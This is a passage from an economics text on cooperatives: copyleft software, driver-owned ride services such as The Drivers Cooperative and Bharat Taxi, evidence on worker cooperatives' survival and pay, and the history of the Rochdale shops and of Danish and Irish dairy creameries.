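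Open code can lose its users to a closed version of itself. Suppose volunteers write a text editor, and a company adds a spelling checker and sells the result without publishing its code. Users move to the better version, the volunteers lose bug reports and new contributors, and the shared version falls behind. Some licences allow this, but a copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License that Richard Stallman first published in 1989, uses copyright law to prevent it. Anyone may use, change and sell the program, but whoever distributes a changed version must publish its code under the same licence. The company could still sell its editor, but the volunteers could copy the spelling checker into theirs.

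Copyleft works like the asset lock in Mill's Paris associations, since nobody can take for themselves what the members have built together. It also reassures competing companies. Intel and Red Hat can both pay people to work on Linux, knowing that neither can turn the other's work into a closed product. Members can still leave with a complete copy, so a leader who treats contributors badly may lose them to a rival version of the same program.

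The General Public License applies only when someone distributes the program, so a company that runs a modified version on its own servers can keep its changes secret. A variant, the Affero General Public License, also covers programs that people use over a network. Wikipedia's license similarly requires anyone who publishes an adapted article to let others reuse it on the same terms.

### Driver-owned ride services

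A driver-owned ride service has almost none of these advantages. Riders won't use an app that has no cars nearby, and drivers won't wait for riders who aren't there. A small fleet also means longer waits, because when cars are spread evenly over a city, the distance to the nearest one shrinks with the square root of their number. If a large company with 10,000 cars can usually reach a rider in four minutes, a cooperative with 100 cars would take about 40, even if it paid its drivers much better.

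The Drivers Cooperative set out to compete with Uber and Lyft in New York. Its co-founder Forman says in *Top Dead Center* that more than 2,500 drivers launched it in 2021. Khafagy (2024) reports in *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share* that it raised $3 million and promised drivers $30 an hour, when Uber drivers averaged $19. The offer particularly appealed to drivers removed from other apps, which fits the stag hunt because they had little to lose by joining.

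The cooperative had trouble finding riders during the pandemic, and in 2021 it won a contract to drive people with disabilities for the city's transit authority. This became its main business. In late 2023 Forman said it was paying drivers for 15,000 trips a week. Uber counted nearly 180 million trips in New York in 2025, or about 3.5 million a week, so the cooperative provided roughly 0.4% as many trips. It had over 9,000 members, according to Platform.coop's *How the Drivers Cooperative Is Helping Immigrant Workers Reclaim Their Power*, but too few passengers of its own. The transit authority gave it the assured market that Luxemburg thought a workers' cooperative needed.

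The cooperative had problems besides critical mass. Three drivers told Khafagy that they had not earned the promised $30, and others complained of late payments. Eleven technical staff resigned together in July 2022. In May 2023, 16 members of an elected drivers' board called for Forman to step down as president. The board was only advisory, and one member said nothing happened, though Forman did later step down. The cooperative's leaders denied misleading drivers or losing money, and said disagreement was part of democracy.

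Bharat Taxi, in India, began with much stronger backing. Eight national cooperative institutions, including the dairy federation Amul and the rural development bank NABARD, founded it in June 2025, according to PIB's *Bharat Taxi* (2026), a factsheet from the Indian government's press office. Drivers pay a subscription instead of a commission and keep the whole fare. They can become part-owners by buying shares worth 500 rupees, and they have reserved seats on the board. The service launched publicly in February 2026.

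Bharat Taxi had 231,000 drivers on 1 March, according to Rediff's *Bharat Taxi Surpasses 2 Million Users, Focuses on Driver Welfare* (2026), and 848,000 by August, along with 4.43 million customers. But IANS's *Bharat Taxi app registers 8.48 lakh drivers, facilitates 11,106 daily rides* (2026) reports that the government told parliament the service was providing only 11,106 rides a day. That is one ride a day for every 76 registered drivers. In Jaipur, PIB counted more than 30,000 drivers in July, and the August figures show 372 rides a day.

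Rides have also grown much more slowly than registrations. When Bharat Taxi had about 400,000 drivers, it was completing over 10,000 rides a day, according to National Herald's *Bharat Taxi enters ride-hailing market with cooperative, driver-owned model*. The number of drivers then doubled, while rides rose by about a tenth. IIM Bangalore, a business school that helped develop the platform, puts the figure higher, at about a million rides a month. That is roughly 33,000 a day, which is still few for half a million drivers.

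The cooperative is still expanding. India's cooperation minister, Amit Shah, formally launched the service in Pune on 15 November 2026 (Indian Cooperative, *Bharat Taxi in Pune; Drivers to Get 100% Earnings*, 2026). Two days later, Shukla's *No More Fare Disputes In Pune* (2026) reported over 60,000 registered drivers in the area, up from about 35,000 shortly before. Pune had averaged 632 rides a day in August.

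A driver can register with Bharat Taxi and keep driving for other companies, so registration is weak evidence of where he will work. In February 2026 one driver had found only two passengers in ten hours online, according to The Hans India's *Inside a Ride with Bharat Taxi*, while rival companies were sending drivers offers of zero commission. If those offers last, drivers will be better off because Bharat Taxi exists, even if it never carries many passengers.

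### Getting past the critical mass

A company can pay both riders and drivers to join early and recover the money later. Forman attributes much of Uber's rise to the billions it got from investors. A cooperative that will not sell control to outsiders has more trouble raising that much, so its founders need cheaper ways to attract early members.

Cooperatives can start in a small area. If the cooperative's 100 cars all work in one hundredth of the city, they are as close together as the company's 10,000 are across the whole city, and riders there wait four minutes. The advantage fades as trips carry drivers out of the area, so this method suits short journeys from a fixed point, such as a railway station. Bharat Taxi's prepaid airport booths and its agreement with the Delhi Metro covering ten stations bring riders to places where drivers are already waiting. But Bharat Taxi also opened in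 eight cities or regions within six months of its launch, which spread its few riders thinly.

Founders can also offer something that is useful to a person even if nobody else joins. An app that records a driver's fares and fuel costs, for example, would save her time at the end of the tax year. Once several hundred drivers in a district had the app, adding ride booking would be much less risky.

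Conditional pledges can bring in drivers and riders at once. Suppose a cooperative will open in a district if 50 drivers each promise ten hours a week and 1,000 residents each prepay $20. If either group falls short, everybody gets their money back plus $1. A failure would cost the cooperative about $1,000 at most, and a success would let the 50 drivers start with $20,000 of prepaid rides. Unlike free registration, the pledges commit people to driving or riding. The incumbent would probably respond by raising drivers' pay in that district or buying off some of the people who had signed, as the old mill did with the bakeries. A short deadline would leave it less time to do so.

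## Worker cooperatives: comparable performance, small numbers

Economists have mostly found that worker cooperatives do about as well as similar conventional firms once they exist, but that few people start them. These firms have been studied more closely than other cooperative systems, partly because some countries' social security records cover every employer. The need for critical mass does little to explain why worker cooperatives are rare in almost every trade, since six people can open a bakery or a cleaning firm, while a ride service needs many drivers and riders to be useful.

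### How few there are

Olsen (2013) estimates in *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* that Americans have founded almost 2,000 worker cooperatives since the 1790s. A 2009 census found 223, with 2,380 workers. In the 1880s the Knights of Labor, a national labour organisation, set up about 200. During the Great Depression the federal government funded 225 to 250 more, which employed over 12,000 people at their peak, but the funding ended in 1938 and all of them were gone by the end of the Second World War. The largest wave came in the 1970s, when small groups of workers started shops and services with their own savings. By 1980 there were at least 750.

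Most firms of any kind close, so the loss of nine in ten of the cooperatives is not proof of failure. Only a quarter of new American workplaces are still open after 17 years, while the cooperatives' closures were counted over periods of up to two centuries.

The numbers have since recovered somewhat. The Democracy at Work Institute and U.S. Federation of Worker Cooperatives' *State of the Sector of Worker Cooperatives and Democratic Workplaces 2025* (2025) lists 820 firms with about 13,520 workers in 2024, up from 254 firms in 2012, and estimates the true total at around 1,300 firms and 16,000 workers. The count is generous because it includes "democratic workplaces" that consult their employees or are still converting to worker ownership, which made up 15% of the firms that answered the survey. A handful of very large cooperatives, mainly of drivers, account for much of the growth in workers,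 while the median firm has eight. Even the higher estimate is only about one in 10,000 American workers.

Other countries have many more:

| Country | Year | Worker cooperatives | People working in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2021 | 17,857 | 441,897 |
| Spain | 2012 | about 17,000 | about 210,000 |
| France | 2014 | 2,600 | 51,000 |
| United States | 2024 | about 1,300 | about 16,000 |
| Britain | about 2015 | 500–600 | – |

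Italy's cooperatives employ about 3% of its private-sector workers, and no country exceeds 4%. The Italian figures appear in Burdin and Landini (2025), *Beliefs and the Demand for Employee Ownership*, and those for Spain, France and Britain in Pérotin (2015), *What Do We Really Know About Workers' Cooperatives?*.

Worker cooperatives are typically no smaller than other firms. In France in 2007, 52% of them had fewer than six employees, compared with 69% of all firms with employees. They also aren't confined to a few industries. Pérotin reports that cooperatives are more likely than other firms to be in manufacturing in France, but less likely in Uruguay. If cooperatives suited only certain kinds of work, we would expect them to be concentrated in the same industries in every country.

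### How long they last

*Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín 2013) follows 29,125 Uruguayan firms that opened between 1997 and 2009. Of these, 223 were worker cooperatives with few or no hired employees at the start. Over the period, 53% of the conventional firms closed, compared with 40% of the cooperatives.

That comparison is biased in favour of the cooperatives. Uruguayan law requires a cooperative to have at least six members, whereas 84% of the conventional firms started with fewer than six workers, and tiny firms close more often. Cooperatives also pay no employer payroll tax on their members' wages. Burdín therefore left out the tiniest firms and adjusted for size, starting wage, industry, year of opening and tax. Cooperatives' risk of closing in a given month was still 29% lower than that of similar conventional firms. Leaving out cooperatives that came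 to rely on hired labour did not change the result.

The advantage came entirely from services, where the risk was 46% lower. Burdín found no significant difference in manufacturing or transport. Service firms need less equipment, which fits the idea that cooperatives struggle to raise capital.

Olsen collected similar figures from other countries. The table shows how many years passed before a given share of firms had closed.

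| Firms | A quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, cooperatives | 2 | 7 | – |
| Uruguay, conventional firms | 2 | 5 | – |
| Britain, cooperatives founded 1982–83 | – | 3 | – |
| Britain, conventional firms founded 1975–79 | – | 4 | – |
| Israel, cooperatives founded 1924–92 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| United States, conventional workplaces | 1 | 5 | 17 |

The Israeli cooperatives did worst. Three quarters had disappeared within ten years, a point that American workplaces took 17 years to reach. Without a figure for conventional Israeli firms, it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to conditions in Israel. Hired workers made up more than 40% of the cooperatives' workforce after 1950, and Olsen suspects that some of the cooperatives counted as failures had turned into ordinary firms. Those would be business successes, but they would still be evidence against the cooperative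 as a lasting form.

The British cooperatives of 1982–83 also did slightly worse than conventional firms, though the median cooperative in an earlier, broader group lasted at least five years. In a Canadian study, 23% of cooperatives were still open after 48 years, but its author compiled the list from registers, directories and newspapers, which may have missed some that closed quickly. Dow reports that new cooperatives in France survived about as well as conventional firms with similar characteristics and founders. Most of this evidence suggests that cooperatives survive at least as well as conventional firms, but whether they last longer depends on the country and the industry.

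Cooperatives' better survival does little to raise their share of firms when there are so few of them to begin with. In an average year in Uruguay, new cooperatives equalled 10% of existing ones, and 7% closed. For conventional firms, both figures were 11%. The number of cooperatives therefore grew by about 3% a year, while the number of conventional firms stayed the same. At those rates, cooperatives would need about eighty years to grow from 1% of a country's firms to 10%.

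### Pay, jobs and output

Cooperatives differ most clearly from conventional firms in how they respond to changes in demand. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) found, using Italian records from 1982 to 1994, that wages fluctuated more in cooperatives and employment fluctuated less. Researchers found much the same among American plywood makers and in Uruguay. When demand falls, cooperatives tend to cut everyone's pay where a conventional firm would lay people off. They also hire less when demand rises, which protects members but slows growth.

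Wages in the Italian cooperatives were 14% lower on average. Some studies elsewhere found higher pay in cooperatives, and others found no difference. Pérotin thinks the results vary partly because members receive some of their income as a share of profits, so the comparison depends on whether it was a good year.

A larger difficulty is that cooperatives and conventional firms differ to begin with. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2026) reports that, in a simple comparison of Italian firms in the same year, allowing for province and industry, cooperatives produced about 30% less value per worker. Worker control could lower output, or people could be forming cooperatives in firms that were already less productive.

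To separate the two, Benveniste studied firms that changed from one type to the other. Since 1985 an Italian law has helped workers at distressed companies buy the assets and reopen the company as a cooperative. The workers put in severance pay, unemployment benefits and sometimes savings, and a state-backed agency adds capital and cheap loans. Benveniste compared 93 of these buyouts with 326 companies that also closed and reopened in the same year but stayed conventional. The firms in each comparison had similar wages, size and hiring three years earlier. The table shows how the buyouts then differed.

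| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Average base wage | −9% |
| Base wage near the top (90th percentile) | −12.7% |
| Base wage in the middle | −5.5% |
| Base wage near the bottom (10th percentile) | −3.5%, possibly chance |
| Total pay, including profit shares | +2.4%, possibly chance |
| Employment in the first year | −36% |
| Employment from the second year on | no detectable difference |
| Value added per worker | +14%, possibly chance |
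| Firms still open after five years | +13 percentage points |

The figure for total pay is an upper limit because Benveniste could not see the profit shares and assumed that every profitable cooperative paid out as much as the rules allowed. In a separate sample, only about 43% of buyout firms paid any profit share in a given year. The true change in pay probably lies between the 9% loss in base wages and no change.

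Wages became more equal mainly because the best-paid earned less. The same happened among people who worked for the firm throughout, so high earners leaving was not the only cause. Buyout firms were also about 30% more likely to have no managers. They seem to have lost managers shortly before the buyout and not replaced them.

The output estimate rests on only 34 buyouts with usable accounts, so the true effect could be a modest loss or a substantial gain. But the estimate is far from the 30% shortfall in the simple comparison, which suggests that most of that shortfall reflects which firms become cooperatives.

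Of these findings, the fall in employment bears most directly on voluntary participation. Benveniste thinks most of the workers who left did so by choice, because a buyout is supposed to keep everyone who wants to stay. Joining meant risking severance pay and unemployment benefits on a firm that had just failed. If he is right, about a third of the workforce turned down a place in a cooperative. The firms later hired replacements.

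Uruguayan workers have taken over failed companies too. In Dean (2024), *Worker takeovers*, these firms survived longer than other cooperatives and conventional firms but paid less than either, partly because skilled people left. Many of the takeovers followed strikes and occupations, and the firms had stood idle for 14 months on average, so the Italian buyouts are probably better evidence of the effect of worker control alone.

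In 2012, Fathi Fakhfakh, Virginie Pérotin and Mónica Gago estimated how much French cooperatives and conventional firms in each industry produced from a given number of workers and amount of equipment. They then calculated what each type of firm would have produced using the other's methods. In several industries, conventional firms would have produced more with the same workers and equipment if they had used the cooperatives' methods. Cooperatives would not have gained by switching in any industry. They also invested as fast as conventional firms in three of seven industries and faster in the other four, which counts against the fear that members close to retirement will cause the firm to underinvest.

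Dow argues that conventional firms don't simply copy cooperatives' methods, even if those methods are better, because some of them depend on who is in charge. A worker who finds a faster way of doing her job may keep it to herself if she expects the owner to raise her targets. She has less reason to hide it from managers she and her colleagues elected.

### Cooperatives that people chose to start

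All of these studies are limited by selection, because cooperatives form where people expect them to work. Founding one takes a group that trusts one another, has some money and believes in the project. Groups without these things mostly don't try, so existing cooperatives may perform better than one started by a typical group would. Selection can also bias the comparison against cooperatives, because people in the United States, Israel, France and Spain start more of them in recessions, when new firms face poor prospects.

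Benveniste's method deals with part of this. Before the change, the two sets of firms had similar losses, and their workers were similar in age and length of service. But he found no close match for 47 of the 140 buyouts, and his data do not include how confident the workers were. Some workers learned that a buyout was possible only because a bankruptcy administrator or an accountant mentioned it, which makes those cases closer to random.

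The evidence therefore describes the cooperatives that people chose to start. It is a weaker guide to what would happen if there were ten times as many, because another thousand cooperatives would have to include groups with less trust or weaker projects. This limitation matters much more for whether cooperatives could displace conventional firms than for whether an existing cooperative is a sound business.

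### Better effort, dearer capital

In the 1990s the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis proposed an explanation for how cooperatives could be both efficient and rare. In their account, an employer cannot write effort into a contract, so it pays workers more than they could get elsewhere, watches them, and dismisses those who slack. The higher pay gives workers like Maria, in the CORE Econ example, something to lose. Watching workers is wasteful because supervisors could be doing other work.

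Bowles and Gintis thought a cooperative could get the same effort more cheaply because its members feel less alienated from the work, share in what they produce, and can easily see what their colleagues are doing. Cooperatives have fewer managers, which fits this argument.

A cooperative has trouble when it needs capital. Lenders worry that borrowers will take big risks with their money, especially when the borrowers have little of their own at stake, so the interest rate rises with the share of the firm's capital that is borrowed. Members could invest more of their own money, but they would then have both their savings and their jobs at risk in the same firm, as Miller described. Either way, a cooperative pays more for capital than a firm with rich owners, who can spread their money over many investments, and the difference is larger when the workers are poorer.

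Suppose better effort is worth $3,000 a year per worker, and each worker needs $50,000 of equipment. If the members have no savings, the cooperative's cost of capital is 12 percentage points higher than a conventional firm's. Each $10,000 of savings per member reduces that gap by two percentage points.

| Savings per member | Extra cost of capital per worker | Cooperative's advantage per worker |
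|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6,000 | −$3,000 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | −$2,000 |
| $30,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

Cooperatives outcompete conventional firms in this industry if workers have more than $30,000. Below that threshold, conventional firms win even though cooperatives produce more with the same people and machines. A cleaning firm that needs only $10,000 of equipment per worker has no threshold, because the extra capital would cost at most $1,200 and better effort is worth $3,000.

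Bowles and Gintis added that a larger cooperative sector would probably make workers richer, which would make cooperatives easier to start. An economy could then settle either with few cooperatives and poor workers or with many cooperatives and richer ones. They suggested subsidies to offset the higher cost of capital. Elster's assurance game also has two stable outcomes, though here the obstacle is workers' lack of wealth.

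Data on new firms support the explanation. Across 90 British manufacturing industries in the early 1980s, heavy equipment and volatile profits discouraged new cooperatives more than new conventional firms. A study of Italian manufacturing from 2003 to 2007 also found fewer new cooperatives where firms needed more capital and the industry was riskier. American cooperatives moved from manufacturing into shops and services during the twentieth century. Those operating in 1980 got 70% of their funding from members or from loans by friends and family. The median member's share in American cooperatives today costs only $875.

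Burdin, who also carried out the Uruguayan study, and Landini object that existing cooperatives often have about as much capital per worker as conventional firms and face similar risks. This objection is not very strong, because cooperatives that could not raise enough capital never opened and so do not appear in the data. Their stronger objection is that cooperatives are also scarce in trades that need little equipment, where the model predicts they should have taken over.

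### Why workers may not trust a founder

Dow agrees that capital matters, but he offers other explanations that would apply even if workers were rich and did not mind risk. The first is that workers cannot tell a good business idea from a bad one.

Suppose a founder wants to start a cooperative by selling memberships to ten workers. A good idea would be worth $40,000 to each member and a bad one nothing, and half of all founders have bad ideas. The workers can't tell good ideas from bad ones, so they will pay at most $20,000 each. A founder with a good idea would collect at most $200,000 for a project worth $400,000. If she could make $300,000 by hiring ten people and keeping the profits, she would do that instead, although the cooperative would have created $100,000 more. Only founders with bad ideas would still sell memberships, and once workers realise this they will pay nothing. This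 is adverse selection again, with founders in place of patients.

Employees don't have to judge the business idea, because they can leave if the wages stop. The conventional firm therefore gets founded even if it would be less productive than a cooperative. Olsen makes the related point that the founder of a cooperative has to share the gains, so an ambitious person with a good idea has a strong incentive to own the firm instead.

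Workers could also buy an existing firm, but they need to know how it would do under their ownership. The owner has an interest in exaggerating, so they have to find out for themselves. Suppose fifty employees would each gain $2,000 from a buyout and a proper study costs $10,000. Together they stand to gain $100,000, but nobody will spend $10,000 to gain $2,000, and each would rather a colleague paid. This is Olson's collective action problem within a single workplace. The Italian cases in which an accountant or administrator suggested the idea fit this explanation well, because an outsider had already done some of the work.

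Dow's third explanation is that even honest cooperatives find it harder to borrow, because lenders risk more with a firm run by workers than workers risk with a firm run by investors. A cooperative that borrows $1 million for machines gets the money at once and repays it over years. Its members could wear out the machines, pay themselves the proceeds and default. An employer could also stop paying wages, but the workers would leave within days, having lost perhaps a week's pay.

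Dow traces all three explanations to the fact that ownership of a machine can be transferred while ownership of a person's skills and time cannot. The third explanation makes much the same predictions as Bowles and Gintis's model, so the data on new firms support both. Unlike their model, the first can explain why cooperatives are scarce even in trades that are cheap to enter, because a cleaning firm still needs a founder with a sound plan. But the first explanation is theoretical, and Dow cites no direct test of it. He thinks subsidies would help with buyouts but do less for new cooperatives, and he sees more promise in federations of cooperatives, which could help start others.

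### What young Italians believe

Burdin and Landini suggest a simpler reason, that people underestimate cooperatives. When something is rare, people judge it from a few examples and remember bad news about them. They may then avoid cooperatives and so keep them rare.

In late 2024 a survey asked 2,000 Italians aged 18 to 30 how cooperatives compare with conventional firms in productivity, survival, equality of pay and job security. Half then saw how 62 researchers had answered similar questions. The young people had been clearly more pessimistic than the researchers, and those who saw the answers became more optimistic on all four points, by 0.10 to 0.13 standard deviations. They also became more willing to support government help for new cooperatives. This effect was small, but about as large as the gap between left-wing and right-wing respondents. It was weaker but still present a week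 later, in what looked like an unrelated opinion poll.

People who had seen the researchers' views were no more likely to say they would join or start a cooperative. In an analysis that Burdin and Landini had not planned in advance, these people ranked cooperatives somewhat higher relative to conventional firms and self-employment, but not relative to the public sector. The experiment gives good evidence that people are pessimistic about cooperatives and that their beliefs can shift, but weak evidence that this pessimism keeps cooperatives rare.

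Some of the pessimism may also be reasonable. When Burdin and Landini asked for the first word that came to mind, the negative answers included "exploitation", "low income" and "precarious". Base wages in Italian cooperatives are lower, and Italy has had trouble with firms that are cooperatives in name only. The 62 researchers had all published on worker ownership, so they may view cooperatives more favorably than economists in general do.

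Familiarity with cooperatives could still matter in ways that a single survey would miss. In the United States, Israel, France and Spain, people start more cooperatives in areas that already have some. Pérotin suggests that existing cooperatives show newcomers that the model can work and teach local banks how to deal with it. Lack of interest seems less likely to explain why cooperatives are rare. Burdin and Landini mention an American experiment in which people choosing between hypothetical jobs preferred firms with workplace democracy, which is hard to reconcile with Nozick's suggestion that few workers want control.

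### The missing buyouts

Most of these explanations apply least well to firms that already exist. A bank can take an existing firm's buildings and machines as security. The firm has also survived the risky early years. Half of new American workplaces close within five years, but half of those that get that far last at least another twelve. Its workers know the business, and nobody has to be persuaded to back a founder's untested plan. Olsen argues that people who want more cooperatives should therefore focus more on buyouts. Yet Americans have started almost all of their cooperatives from scratch, and in France in 2014 only 12% of new cooperatives came from rescues of failing companies.

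Money alone doesn't explain why worker cooperatives are rare. American law gives tax breaks to owners who sell to their employees, and since 1974 thousands of firms have become majority employee-owned through share plans held in trust. These firms employ more than a million people, with a median of 135 employees per firm, but their employees rarely get to vote their shares. The same tax breaks are available for sales to worker cooperatives, but hardly anyone has used them for that purpose.

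Dow's point about the cost of research applies to both kinds of sale, so it cannot explain why one is common and the other rare. Perhaps retiring owners and their lenders prefer to leave the existing managers in charge, but Olsen leaves the question open. Buyouts may be growing more common. In the latest American census, 29% of the firms that answered had begun as conventional businesses. Workers led 47% of those conversions, up from 40% in the previous census.

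## Consumer, farm and credit cooperatives: where they spread and where they did not

Shoppers, farmers and borrowers have built much larger cooperatives than workers have. By 1914 more than four fifths of Denmark's milk went to farmer-owned creameries. The same kinds of cooperative also failed, sometimes in a neighbouring country and once on the same street, which helps show what success depended on.

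### Two shops in Toad Lane

In 1833 a group of workers in Rochdale opened a cooperative shop in Toad Lane. It gave its customers credit, couldn't collect what they owed, and closed within about two years. Several hundred such shops had opened in Britain around 1830, and few lasted the decade. In December 1844 another group, the Rochdale Society of Equitable Pioneers, opened a shop in the same lane with £28 and a small stock of flour, butter, sugar and oatmeal. This one took only cash, and it had 600 members by 1850 and 3,450 by 1860.

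The Pioneers sold at ordinary local prices, paid fixed interest on members' capital, and divided most of the remaining profit among members in proportion to what they had bought. Their success made this dividend on purchases popular, though they did not invent it. With a dividend of 10%, a family that spent £20 a year at the shop received £2, and would have received £1 if it had bought half of those groceries elsewhere. Many members left their dividends in the society to earn interest, so the shop raised capital from people who had never had savings to invest.

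Existing members also gained from newcomers. Suppose 50 members spend £20 a year each and the shop keeps 15% of sales, or £150, after paying for its stock. If rent and wages take £60, the members share £90, a dividend of 9%. With 200 members the shop keeps £600, and even if rent and wages rise to £150, the dividend goes up to about 11%. A shop's members therefore do better by letting everyone in, whereas members of a worker cooperative can gain by hiring people instead of admitting them.

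Nobody had to join, and members could shop elsewhere. The society could pay the dividend only to members, so it needed no contract to keep its customers. The state contributed little except a legal framework. An act of 1852 gave cooperatives their own legal status, and another in 1862 gave members limited liability and allowed one society to own shares in another. Societies in the north of England used the 1862 act to set up what became the Co-operative Wholesale Society, which bought and later manufactured goods for them.

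The cooperative shops took trade from small shopkeepers, some of whom adulterated their food and kept customers by letting them run up debts. Customers who owed a grocer money could not easily switch shops, even if his flour was bad. Buying for cash ended this dependence, but the poorest customers couldn't pay cash and stayed with the shopkeepers. In the 1890s Scottish butchers fought back by persuading livestock auctioneers to refuse bids from cooperatives, which then had to find other suppliers.

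By 1914 Britain had about 1,400 consumer societies with three million members. The economist James Jefferys estimated that they made 6 to 7% of all retail sales in 1900 and 10 to 12% in 1950, which was close to their peak. Their share had roughly halved by the 1980s.

The dividend lost much of its appeal when shops began to compete on price. Until 1964, manufacturers of many branded goods could fix the retail price, so a cooperative's dividend was one of the few discounts a shopper could get. Parliament then banned most of this price-fixing, and supermarkets cut their prices, letting shoppers save immediately instead of waiting months for a dividend.

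The societies were also slow to build large shops and buy in bulk, although they had tried self-service early. In 1958 a commission under the Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell urged nearly a thousand of them to merge into two or three hundred, but each had its own elected committee, and most were reluctant to give up their independence. The societies owned the wholesale society but did not have to buy from it, so it could not match the buying power of a chain that stocked every branch centrally. Their customers were free to leave, and they left for rivals that were mostly cheaper and not obviously exploitative.

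### Why Danish farmers signed away their milk

Danish dairy cooperatives began with the steam-driven continuous cream separator, which dates from 1878. Until about 1880 most farmers made butter at home in small batches, from herds of six to ten cows on average, and got a poor price because wholesalers wanted large, uniform lots. The separator could skim milk that had come some distance by road, so farmers could pool their milk, but a creamery needed about 400 cows to run cheaply. Farmers opened the first cooperative creamery in 1882, and by 1900 there were about 1,100.

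Fresh milk does not travel far, so a private creamery might become the only buyer in its district and pay what it liked. Farmers who owned the creamery avoided this, but they still depended on each other to keep delivering. If the owners of 400 cows borrow 12,000 kroner for a creamery, they owe 30 kroner a cow. If the owners of 100 cows then leave without paying, the others owe 40 kroner a cow and have less milk to cover the running costs. Some of them may leave too, which adds to the burden on the rest. Departures also disrupted the collection routes, and carting the milk was a quarter or more of a creamery's running costs.

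Henriksen, Hviid and Sharp (2012) argue in *Law and peace* that Denmark's cooperative creameries needed courts that would enforce farmers' promises, in addition to the rural social cohesion that historians used to credit for their success. They studied the minute books of 215 creameries. Members typically promised to deliver all the milk they did not use at home until the creamery had repaid its loan, which usually took ten years. Of 49 complete sets of rules, 19 banned leaving during that time and 28 allowed it only if the member paid part of the debt, gave up a share of the assets, or both. Some creameries also charged an exit fee, in one case 50 kroner a cow, when a cow was worth between 150 and 300.

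Danish judges enforced these rules even when the payment was plainly a penalty. In 1909 a landowner stopped supplying milk from 40 cows to a creamery that relied on 484 cows. The arbitrator ordered him to resume, reasoning that one departure might do little harm, but if others followed, the creamery could fail, and by then it would be too late to hold the first member to leave responsible. The creamery needed a minimum supply of milk to survive, and the ruling stopped members from leaving one by one until deliveries fell below it.

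The creameries were less strict than their rules. Henriksen and colleagues found 257 cases in which members left or asked to leave. The creameries agreed in 55% of them and refused in 19%, and in 25% members broke the rules by stopping deliveries or selling their milk elsewhere. About half of the members who gave a reason complained about transport or wanted to join a new creamery closer to home.

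Members also had reason to cheat. At first the creameries could not measure the fat in milk, so they paid by weight, typically the price of one pound of butter for every 28 pounds of milk. A farmer who added 28 pounds of water was paid for an extra pound of butter and also got a larger share of the year's profit. Others skimmed off the cream or stopped milking before the last milk, which is by far the richest. The minute books record 275 cases of fraud, for which the creameries expelled 59 members. A Funen creamery let one man off with a caution in 1888 because he was poor and had many children, but such leniency was rare. Cases became less frequent after the early 1890s, and paying for fat content eventually removed most of the temptation.

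Farmers joined Danish creameries voluntarily, but their continued membership was not voluntary by the definition used here, because a member who left early faced a penalty. One can defend this arrangement in the same way as a mortgage, because the farmer knew the terms before signing, the obligation ended on a known date, and the creamery might never have opened without it. Part of what he paid on leaving was his share of a debt he had agreed to. Still, the most successful cooperatives in this section succeeded partly by limiting the freedom to leave, which the optimists rely on.

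The Danish state supplied very little, and had no law specifically for cooperatives until 1999. But farmers had a constitutional right to form associations, freedom to write their own rules, and courts that were cheap to use. Many also owned land they could mortgage.

### The same creameries in Ireland

Ireland had been Britain's main butter supplier when Denmark was a minor one, and the leaders of the Irish cooperative movement copied the Danes. The Irish cooperatives did much less well, as the table shows.

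| | Denmark | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperative creamery | 1882 | 1889 |
| Cooperatives as a share of all creameries, 1906 | over 80% | 44% |
| Members' liability for debts | unlimited | limited to their shares |
| Share of capital borrowed | over 70% | about 45% |
| Share of the British butter market, 1860 | 0.6% | 46.6% |
| Share of the British butter market, 1910 | 35.2% | 11.9% |

Danish farmers mostly founded creameries themselves, whereas in Ireland a national body, the Irish Agricultural Organisation Society, set out to persuade people to cooperate. Horace Plunkett, a landowner's son and Unionist politician, founded it in 1894. *Contracts and cooperation*, by Henriksen, McLaughlin and Sharp, reports that the society's model contract did not require members to deliver their milk until 1902, and that the only penalty then was losing their shares. A stricter rule in 1908 charged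 members a shilling per cow for each day they withheld their milk.

The Tipperary creamery tried to enforce the 1908 rule against a farmer named Hanley, who had joined but never delivered any milk. In 1912 the Irish Court of Appeal held that the rule was an unreasonable restraint of trade, partly because it had no limit of time or distance. The movement redrafted the rule to cover a definite area, and the courts upheld the new version in 1916. But the new version still had no time limit, and in 1919 the House of Lords ruled against it in another case. The society's secretary, Robert Anderson, later thought that a fixed period, like the Danish creameries' ten years, would have saved the rule.

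Private creameries had an interest in the outcome. Anderson believed that Cleeve's, the largest of them, was behind Hanley's case, since Hanley had been selling it his milk. If so, the company protected itself by financing a lawsuit, which is cheaper than selling at a loss, as the Wolverhampton lockmakers' rivals did. Cooperatives also competed with one another for milk, mainly in the north. Cooperative and private creameries both tried to keep their farmers by making loans to be repaid in milk, but the farmers could repay in cash when it suited them.

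The legal explanation is weakened by the fact that the Irish cooperatives were already lagging before 1912. Until then the courts had rarely refused to enforce an exclusive contract, and for its first 13 years the movement did not ask for one. The 1919 ruling also doesn't show what farmers wanted. History Ireland's *A higher tribunal than the House of Lords* reports that rival creameries had to pay more to secure their supplies, or accept worse milk. This hurt the creameries but benefited farmers who sold to the highest bidder, at least until the creameries they left had to close.

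O'Rourke (2007), in *Culture, Conflict and Cooperation*, blamed conflict over land reform and over whether Ireland should govern itself for holding back cooperation there. He found that Catholicism did not make cooperation harder in Ireland, although some economists had argued that it makes people less willing to trust one another. Cooperation was more common in Ulster than elsewhere in Ireland, and weaker in counties with more attacks on people and property during the Land War of 1880 to 1882, when tenants fought landlords over rents and evictions. Tenants in those counties had reason to distrust a scheme promoted by a landowner's son.

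These explanations can both be right, since members who distrust each other have more need of a contract. Farming also differed, as Irish farmers could make good money by selling live cattle to Britain, and they fed their cows on grass, so they had little milk in winter. Many creameries were therefore short of milk for months while they still had loans to repay.

The creameries' gains did not reach everyone. Women did most of Ireland's dairy work in the nineteenth century, but men did most of it by the First World War (Bourke 1990, *Dairymaids and housewives*). The creameries were one cause, along with male-only agricultural colleges and laws limiting women's hours. Moving butter-making from the farmhouse to a factory probably raised household income, but it took the work, and the control that went with it, away from women.

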